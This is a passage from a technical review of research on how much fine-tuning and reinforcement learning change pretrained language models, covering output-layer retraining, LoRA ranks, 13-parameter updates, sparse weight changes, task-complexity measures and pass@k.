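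The safety result shows that the base model's hidden state already contained enough information to trigger refusals on requests like those in AdvBench. A model that refused every request would also score zero on toxicity and harm, but the other two columns rule out such a model, since it would solve no mathematics problems and give no informative answers. The table does not test whether the new output layer can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one that sounds similar.

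The new output layer did not fully close the gap with the chat model in mathematics. On the pastry problem, the model with the new layer copied the chat model's orderly approach and got all three subtotals right, but it added them up to $894, the same error that the digit the base model rated most likely would have produced. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context. They also found that the new layer brought the divergence from the chat model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where fine-tuning changes predictions most, but reduced it less after that.

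Much of what the output layer learned transferred to a larger model. In a variant, Chen and colleagues trained a linear correction that used only the 7-billion-parameter base model's scores for its most likely tokens. They then attached it to the 13-billion-parameter base model without further training. The larger model's harm rate fell from 80% to 0%, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. Because the correction was never trained with the larger model, it probably helped that model use mathematical ability it already had.

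"Superficial" in this experiment means shallow in the network, not that the behavior was likely in the base model or that a few examples are enough to teach it. The distinction matters for interpreting the LIMA rows. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 base models on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and the 7-billion-parameter model's harm rate rose from 66% to 84%, while its average harm grade rose from 3.84 to 4.63 out of 5. The larger model's harm rate changed by only two points, which is within the noise for 100 prompts.

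A likely explanation for the base model's lower harm rate is that it often fails to give usable answers to requests of any kind, including harmful ones. LIMA's examples teach it to answer, and only 13 of them demonstrate refusing. Fine-tuning would then have made the model better able to answer harmful requests without teaching it much about refusing them.

The result doesn't hold for every base model. After LIMA tuning, the harm rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 92% to 68%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 29% to 17%. These rates were still well above those of the models' official fine-tuned versions, 6% and 0%. Both models also got worse at mathematics, with Mistral's GSM8K accuracy dropping from 22.4% to 1.4%, so some of the improvement in safety may come from worse answers. LIMA's thousand mostly helpful examples can make a base model answer like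 an assistant without reliably making it refuse harmful requests.

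## How small the change to the weights can be

Chen and colleagues confined training to the output layer, a matrix with about 131 million entries in the smaller Llama 2 model. Other researchers let training change every layer but limited how many values it could set, in one case to 13. If such a small change makes a model much better at a task, the change can't contain the ability, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. This argument works well for knowledge but much less well for behavior, because a tiny change to the weights can alter nearly everything a model writes.

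### Low-rank updates

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry, so a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has $mn$ trainable numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices instead. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write the result as

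$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. That leaves $r(m+n)$ trainable numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can set 16,777,216 numbers, LoRA at rank 16 can set 131,072, and LoRA at rank 1 can set 8,192, or about 0.05% of the total.

The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the update can push the layer's output. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so an input $x$ gives

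$$W'x=Wx+\alpha\,b\,(a\cdot x).$$

The update always pushes the output along the same line $b$, and the input only determines how far and which way.

### Two earlier results

The idea that fine-tuning needs few numbers is older than chat models. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a short list of numbers $v$ and used a fixed random projection $P$ to spread it over all of a model's weights:

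$$\theta=\theta_0+P(v).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of entries $v$ needs to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's score. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 entries to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608.

As the team pretrained a model from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell, although pretraining never used those tasks. This suggests that pretraining reduces the number of parameters needed to specify later tasks. However, 90% of full fine-tuning's score is a low threshold for yes-or-no questions. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the threshold is 76.5%, and guessing gets half of the answers right on a balanced test.

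Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, compressed the change after ordinary fine-tuning instead. They subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then kept only the sign of each difference and one average size per matrix:

$$\hat\Delta=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{ij}|\Delta_{ij}|.$$

After a brief adjustment of the sizes, the compressed version of Llama 2 7B Chat scored 20.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 22.7% for the original. Its average MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 6.56 to 6.47.

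So most of the fine-tuning survives when only the sign of each weight's change is kept. But one bit for each of 7 billion weights is still almost 0.9 gigabytes, which is plenty of room for new knowledge. The change also wasn't low-rank. Keeping only the 128 strongest directions in each matrix's difference gave 12% to 18% on GSM8K, depending on the final adjustment, while the base model scored 13.6%. LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change can be enough for a task, but full fine-tuning evidently doesn't always make one.

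### Where rank 1 is enough

In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues compared LoRA at ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They searched for the best learning rate in each case, which matters because LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

For SFT on small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. On larger datasets, low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning at first and then learned more slowly, apparently because it had run out of capacity. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't help. Applying LoRA only to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, gave worse results even with the same number of trained values.

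In reinforcement learning on math problems, rank-1 updates matched full fine-tuning to within noise. The main experiments used the Llama-3.1-8B base model because Qwen's pretraining included data chosen to improve mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A larger run with Qwen3-8B-Base gave the same result. Models at every rank wrote longer reasoning and backtracked and checked their work more as training went on.

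A newer test supports this for mathematics but gives some reason for caution elsewhere. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the same Qwen3 base model on very hard math problems. LoRA at rank 1 reached 79.3% and full fine-tuning 77.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. At ranks 128 and 256, accuracy fell below 5%. This probably reflects unstable training under Kazakov and Javat's settings, since these ranks have more capacity than rank 1 and Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same model. On logic puzzles, though, LoRA at rank 8 reached only 11.8%, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning. That was a single run, but it suggests that low-rank LoRA may not match full fine-tuning on every kind of reasoning.

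The base model mattered far more than the rank. Under the same procedure, Llama 3.1 8B never scored above 4% on the hard math problems with any of the small updates tested. Kazakov and Javat suggest that the amount of pretraining explains the gap, since Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, but they acknowledge that the models also differ in architecture and data.

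### One bit per attempt

Schulman and colleagues expected rank 1 to be enough because of how little information a reward carries. In the algorithms they used, the model writes a whole response and gets one score, such as right or wrong. The text came from the model itself, so only the score brings in anything new about the task. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the score carries on average

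$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, about 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and nothing if the model always fails.

One Thinking Machines Lab run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA update to Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable numbers, which could store about 6 million bits if, as earlier research suggests, a network can hold roughly 2 bits per number. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, using about 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results.

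In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that pretraining provides up to 16 bits of information per token at first and about 3 bits for most of the run. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it gets one bit of feedback receives 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less. For tasks that take an agent a million tokens, it receives millions of times less. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning builds great depth in the areas that developers train on but adds much less breadth than pretraining did.

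He notes that these numbers are upper limits and that training may absorb less. He also notes that developers can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked, for example, is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Schulman and colleagues add that the figure of one bit per attempt may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO.

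The ceiling is also higher than "one bit" suggests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards could carry 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, which is as much data as the plain text of a novel. The key to the substitution cipher, which a base model would practically never use, takes only 88 bits. Ord's own examples of narrow depth include programs that learned Go by reinforcement learning and became much better than humans, although their training could extract more than one bit from each game. The argument makes it very unlikely that rewards supply a model's broad factual knowledge, but it doesn't rule out new skills.

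### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts by factoring each frozen matrix into its singular value decomposition, $W\approx U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the input directions to which the matrix responds most strongly, those of $U$ are the matching output directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the strengths. In their main experiments they kept only the top two. The update is

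$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\right)V^\top.$$

Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix, and training sets only the $u$ numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$. Many weight matrices can share the same $v$, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number. The update to each weight matrix can only recombine directions that the matrix already uses heavily.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120 numbers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues think SFT needs more trained numbers because it teaches the model to reproduce every token of an example, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Under reinforcement learning, features of a response that don't affect the reward tend to cancel out over many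 samples.

On harder tests, 13 numbers recovered less of the gain:

| Test | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
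| Average | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

Training 13 numbers gave, on average, 66% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. On Minerva Math, a set of technical problems, 13 numbers gave only 11%. Smaller models needed more numbers, and for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, 16 gave 29% of the average improvement.

Twenty-six bytes is too small to hold a method for solving competition problems, so whatever the model used to solve the extra problems was there before this training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that only the style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. Their larger updates did tend to produce longer responses and higher rewards. But "style" understates the importance of a change that makes wrong answers right, as it did with the words that Li and colleagues called stylistic.

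These results have several weaknesses as evidence about base models. Alibaba's post-training may have supplied much of the ability, as with Muennighoff and colleagues' starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which appears to be a base model, responded less, recovering only 29% of the average gain from full fine-tuning with 196 trained numbers, though it recovered 70% with 392.

The size of the gain is also unclear, because Morris and colleagues give two GSM8K scores for the untrained model. Training 13 numbers added 15 points if the starting score was 76%, but less than 4 if it was the 88.2% in their table. The two starting scores come from different set-ups. Morris and colleagues took the table's scores for the untrained and fully trained models from an earlier study, SimpleRL-Zoo, which is about base models according to its title. If the untrained scores belong to the base version of Qwen, the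 table compares models with different starting points, and part of the apparent gain came from Alibaba's post-training.

Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility because Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. If that exposure explains the difference, the ability still came from pretraining, but it could be closer to recall than to general reasoning.

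Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended TinyLoRA to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA, with updates that took up about 14,800 times less space. The researchers first trained a larger LoRA model by reinforcement learning, then trained the tiny update to imitate it token by token. On mathematics, this produced about 10% more reward than training the tiny update directly. The final change to the weights can therefore be small even when it was found by first training a much larger one.

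A small update also limits memorization. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at least the training accuracy minus a penalty whose main term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}},$$

where $C$ is the update's size in bits and $m$ the number of training problems. For 208 bits (26 bytes) and 7,500 problems, the penalty is about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 LoRA with 3 million 16-bit numbers it is far above 100 points, so the guarantee is empty. A model with a 26-byte update can't have learned thousands of answers by heart during that training, although it may have memorized some of them in pretraining.

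### Sparse updates and rounding

Most weights barely change during reinforcement learning, even when developers let it change all of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged to within 0.00001. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86%. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), only 6% to 15% of weights were unchanged. When they repeated two reinforcement learning runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the new models performed at least as well as the originals and had nearly the same weights.

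These updates are sparse but not low-rank. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A sparse matrix can even have full rank, as does a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where only 0.02% of the entries are nonzero.

How many of the weights change seems to depend mainly on whose text the model learns from. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. This fits the comparisons of next-token predictions, where SFT on another model's reasoning changed the predictions more than reinforcement learning did.

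Rounding accounts for part of the effect too. Most developers run their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that at each training step about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient, the signal used to decide which way to move them, but about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest change bfloat16 can register is about 0.00008. A typical step in reinforcement learning moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it takes around 26 steps in the same direction to change the bfloat16 value. The paper also cites a finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

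*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but does not explain where the changes fall, since reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions. The share of unchanged weights also falls as training continues, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), though in one run that Mukherjee and colleagues tracked, it seemed to settle at about 80%. A figure such as "86% unchanged" therefore depends on the number format, the learning rate and the length of the run as well as on what the model learned. The 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights that did change still amount to tens of billions of numbers.

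### The same score from different changes

Two fine-tuned models can do equally well on a task after quite different changes to their weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of a matrix, its main input or output directions, before and after training. They called a direction $y$ in the trained matrix an intruder dimension if it resembled none of the original directions $x_i$:

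$$\max_i \cos(y,x_i)<\varepsilon,$$

where the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. LoRA produced intruders among the ten strongest directions of many matrices. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and mostly made small adjustments to existing directions.

LoRA models usually forgot less of their pretraining than fully fine-tuned models with the same task accuracy, but with some settings they forgot more. Shrinking the intruder dimensions after training made the models clearly better at predicting ordinary text again, with little loss of task accuracy. Training fewer parameters therefore doesn't guarantee less forgetting. A successful LoRA run also shows only that some small change is enough for the task, not that full fine-tuning of a commercial model makes a similar change.

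### Small changes with large effects

The number of trained values limits how much information training can add to a model, but a little information can change behavior a lot. "Refuse every request" takes very little information to specify, yet a model that followed it would behave completely differently. A rank-1 update acts on every token the model reads or writes, and training one number that multiplies a fixed direction could be enough to raise one token's score by 9.2 relative to all the others. That would take the token's probability from 1% to 99%. Conversely, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes thousands of weights and has no effect on the output.

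Training on a narrow topic can also affect how a model processes text on other topics. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 20 models they had trained on false facts, for example about baking, and 13 narrowly trained models from earlier research, such as ones trained to give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, recorded the activations (the numbers the network computes internally) at the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two versions.

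The difference revealed the training topic even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the team translated the difference into tokens, the finance model's included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added an amplified copy of the difference to a model's activations while it generated text. With this addition, a model trained to express a love of cats answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about "cozy cat coffee".

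An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without them, which could ask each model 50 questions, identified it for 39%. Ordinary questioning often missed a change that affected how the network processed unrelated text. The models trained on bad financial advice also misbehaved on other subjects, so narrow training can change a model's outputs more broadly as well as its internal processing.

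The traces are not a reliable measure of behavioral change either. Minder and colleagues suspect that they are a form of overfitting, because every training example shares one theme, and mixing in ordinary pretraining text removed most of them. Broad chat training changes how a model answers almost every question, but it left few traces or none, so it is much harder to detect by this measure than training on a few false facts about cakes.

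## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

A thousand examples, a 1,011-token prompt and 13 trained numbers are all small amounts, but in different units. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert them all to bits by asking how long a computer program must be to reach a given score. On some tests, a few hundred bytes are enough for a large part of the improvement, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. But program length ignores computing time, so a skill that takes an enormous amount of training can still have a short program.

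### Task complexity

A task, in this framework, is a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics, for example, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ whose average score is at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}.$$

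The program must be self-contained, so anything it needs to know about English or arithmetic adds to its length. The conditional version lets the program read a language model's weights $\theta$ for free:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The difference between the two, $C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, is the information that the model contains about the task.

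The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a long program on their own but only a short one given a pretrained model. This wording no longer mentions "formats", so a short program that turns wrong answers into right ones counts as support, which brings the hypothesis close to the knowledge reading. It implies little about how likely the base model is to produce a behavior, since a short program can also specify something the model would almost never write, such as text in a particular cipher.

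Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any working program gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs and recorded each one's length and score.

### Turning prompts, data and adapters into programs

Each program is a Python script, usually with a data file. Software libraries, including the code that runs language models, don't count towards its length.

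For prompting, the file holds a prompt compressed by arithmetic coding. This method uses the model's own predictions, so a token the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. The script decompresses the prompt, puts it before each question and runs the model.

For fine-tuning on examples, the file holds the examples, compressed in the same way. The script decompresses them and trains the model on them before the model answers questions. The file doesn't need to store the trained weights, because the script recreates them.

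For small weight changes, the file stores the trained numbers of a low-rank update (LoRA), usually at 16 bits each. A rank-1 update with 3 million numbers would take 48 million bits, or 6 megabytes. Bayesian-LoRA, a variant, also learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.

The team used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two Olmo3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion. The training data for all three is public. The team tested the models on GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or using only lowercase letters.

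### A few hundred bytes and a few gigabytes

Without help, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. These are some of the best programs found for each model. BLEU scores translations out of 100 by how closely their wording matches a reference translation.

| Base model and test | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
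| Olmo3-7B, translation | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 50 billion | 58.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU on translation without help. The shortest programs mostly use prompts, medium-length ones use training examples, and the longest store adapters or whole models.

In the prompting programs, the script alone takes 3,704 bits. If the programs of 4,358 and 3,992 bits are of this kind, their compressed prompts take about 650 and 290 bits, or 82 and 36 bytes. Thirty-six bytes are enough to prompt the model to translate but too few to hold a French vocabulary, so the French must have come from pretraining. When the team applied the same methods to an Olmo3-7B network with random weights, the best GSM8K score was 1.1%.

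This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but the same measurements show that post-training makes a large difference. The base version of Olmo3-7B needs a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes, to reach its best GSM8K score. For the fine-tuned versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improve the score, and most of a program that short can be script. Post-training has stored in the weights information that a user of the base model would have to supply. It also raised the best score the team could reach with SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

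In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that their result supports the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information". This is reasonable if the comparison is with pretraining, which used 23.7 terabytes of text for Olmo3-7B. But 625 kilobytes is enough to describe a lot of new behavior.

The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 are probably a large overestimate. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits, so the best program apparently stored the whole fine-tuned model. The team trained that model on its full set of GSM8K-style examples, which compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that contained the examples and repeated the training should therefore reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. On that estimate, SmolLM3 needs megabytes to reach its plateau, and post-training still shortens the program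 by a factor of about 3,000.

### Replies to earlier studies

Raghavendra and colleagues argued against the hypothesis because accuracy keeps rising as the fine-tuning set grows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is why their definition includes a target score. A task can take little information to do well and far more to do very well. For example, with Olmo3-32B, reaching 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits as reaching 72.2%, and even the largest programs did not improve much on 78.4%. This answers the objection, but it also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a defender can always choose a lower target.

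BitDelta compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per weight. Vergara-Browne and colleagues consider this a poor estimate of the information added, because for SmolLM3 it comes to 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed GSM8K examples. Their objection holds for training on a single task. But SmolLM3's actual post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, which would take more than 3 billion bits to store even if compressed to a tenth of a bit per token. For a full post-training run, one bit per weight may well be a shorter description than the compressed training data.

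Chen and colleagues retrained only the output layer and concluded that mathematical reasoning needs more than superficial knowledge. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this method on Olmo3-7B, it produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to knowledge that a linear layer can read. That answers the claim about reasoning if "superficial" means "needs little information", but Chen and colleagues meant "shallow in the network".

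### How much weight the estimates can bear

Every length in the table is an upper bound, so a shorter program may exist. The team looked for shorter programs by combining compressed examples with a few trained numbers, but found none. They say their programs may already be close to the shortest possible, or this method may just have failed. Morris and colleagues' 13 trained numbers take up 208 bits, but their starting model was already fine-tuned, and a full program would also need a script.

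Program length also depends on which software libraries are left out of the count. A theorem guarantees that changing the programming language changes every task's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant could easily exceed 4,358 bits, so the exact length of the shortest programs means little. Comparisons within the same setup are more informative. A program that runs the base model with no prompt takes 2,952 bits, so the 72.2% result needed only about 1,400 bits more.

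The program's length also leaves out the work of finding it. The team tried many settings and counted only the resulting programs. This is legitimate for measuring how much information the final program contains, but it understates how hard it is to bring out the ability without already having the program.

GSM8K is also an easy test by 2026 standards. Morris and colleagues got Qwen3-8B to score 94.7% on it by training just 13 parameters. On IFEval, programs built on a random network reached 26.6%, probably because nonsense can satisfy a rule such as "no commas". Low complexity on these tests doesn't show that research mathematics or long software projects would also take only kilobytes.

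The comparison before and after post-training has two further problems. The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why the fine-tuned models need such short programs. Their "pretrained" checkpoints also come from the end of the first stage of pretraining. SmolLM3 was trained on 3.2 trillion more tokens in later pretraining stages before post-training, so some of the apparent effect of post-training may come from those stages.

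### Short programs that run for a long time

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. The rules and the learning procedure fit into a short program, which plays better than any human if it runs long enough. Expert Go therefore has low task complexity even without a pretrained model.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show a flaw in standard measures of information. AlphaZero's weights hold megabytes of tactics and strategy, which took thousands of hours on specialized processors to find. Standard information theory nevertheless implies that it learned almost nothing, because a fixed procedure can't add more information than its own description contains.

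Suppose one base model already plays expert Go and another has never encountered the game. A short program can get expert play from either, because the program for the second can include the rules and a self-play procedure. The conditional complexity of expert play therefore differs between the two models by at most the length of that program, even though only the first has the skill.

The same applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A few kilobytes of code could generate logic puzzles, check the answers and train a model on them for months. The resulting skill would have low task complexity even if the base model would never have solved such a puzzle, so a short description doesn't establish that the base model already had the skill.

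This objection applies more strongly to programs that train on stored examples, because that training could build something new. A prompting program does no training and only runs the model on each question, so the objection doesn't apply to it. If the 4,358-bit and 3,992-bit programs use prompts, as seems likely, they remain strong evidence that the base models could already do school mathematics and translate.

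A natural repair is to limit the running time. Finzi and colleagues do this with a measure they call epiplexity. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $t$, they choose the one that minimizes

$$\mathrm{len}(P)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

Epiplexity is the length of that program, and it measures the structure that an observer with limited time can extract. The other term measures the part that still looks random. On this view, AlphaZero's strategies count as information because a program with little time can't work them out from the rules.

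In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the outcome of cellular automata, where a row of 64 cells changes 48 times according to a fixed rule. The models soon predicted one rule perfectly and made no progress on another. On a third, they improved slowly throughout training and absorbed a lot of structure. The three rules are about equally short, so a rule's length doesn't indicate how much there is to learn from its results. Finzi and colleagues suggest that their measure could also show what new data adds to a pretrained model, but they haven't tested this. Doing so would require choosing a time limit, which is as hard to do in a principled way as choosing a limit on program length.

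### Information absorbed during training

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the training run itself. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the final model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

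This measure is large when the model predicts early training examples poorly but learns from them how to predict new ones. It is about zero when the labels are random, even if the model memorizes every label. An adapter file would be the same size in both cases.

Donoway and colleagues argue that accuracy, loss curves and ordinary description length can't cleanly distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one, partly because a model with a hidden ability can have the same starting score as a model without it. They instead look at how the amount of information a model absorbs per example changes. If the model has to learn many separate pieces before it can do a task, each example should become more useful as training covers more of the pieces. If the model already has the ability, a few examples may be enough to determine which of its existing skills it uses.

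One surprising example can provide many bits of information. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts a certain yes-or-no label, seeing that label removes 10 bits of uncertainty about which rule is correct. On average, though, a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit.

Learning the format of the answers produces an early burst of information, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They develop their account with simplified models and say a companion study confirms the predicted difference between teaching and elicitation.

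### Guarantees for models trained with RLVR

Zhu and colleagues put short descriptions to more practical use in a bound on accuracy, where the penalty on new problems is smaller when the update takes fewer bits to describe. They applied the bound to Qwen3.5-4B after RLVR. Each update consists of 3,984 numbers rounded to one of five values. The compressed updates range from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for writing database queries.

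The mathematics update takes 7,726 bits, and the training set has 456,285 problems. The main part of the penalty is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{7{,}726\times\ln 2}{2\times 456{,}285}}\approx 0.077,$$

or 7.7 percentage points. Allowing for the limited number of problems and responses used to measure accuracy brings it to about 11. With 95% confidence, the model's accuracy on new problems from the same source is no more than that far below its measured accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the starting model's and 6 to 11 points below the trained model's measured accuracy.

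Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model new capabilities that carry over to new problems. The guarantee supports the claim that the capabilities carry over, but it can't show that they are new. Under the task-complexity definition, an update of less than a kilobyte would count as evidence that the model nearly had them already. The computing-time objection also applies here, since the guarantee doesn't account for the computation used to train the larger model that the small update imitates.

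Their tests across subjects offer a better clue. The model trained only on mathematics had a guaranteed score 25.9 points higher than the starting model's on general-knowledge questions. These cover subjects such as medicine and law, which the model could hardly have learned from mathematics problems. But both sets of questions require the final answer in a marked box, and careful working helps with both, so the gain probably came from habits that helped the model use knowledge it already had.

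## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may have gained a new ability or may only use an old one more reliably. Average accuracy, which Zhu and colleagues' guarantees cover, can't distinguish the two. Many researchers let the starting model try each problem hundreds of times and count how many problems it solves at least once. On standard mathematics tests, small base models given enough attempts usually solve about as many problems as their trained versions, or more, so the training mostly improved reliability. In experiments that controlled the pretraining data, reinforcement learning also produced solutions that the base model practically never found, but only by extending skills the model already had.

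### Solving a problem at least once

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If a model solves a particular problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Drawing exactly $k$ answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the correct answers $c$, and calculate

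$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is about 78%.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt, while a trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 80% of the test and the base model solves about 1%. The base model catches up at about 160 attempts per problem, and by 256 it has solved about 92% of the problems at least once. Almost anyone would still prefer to use the trained model, even though the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

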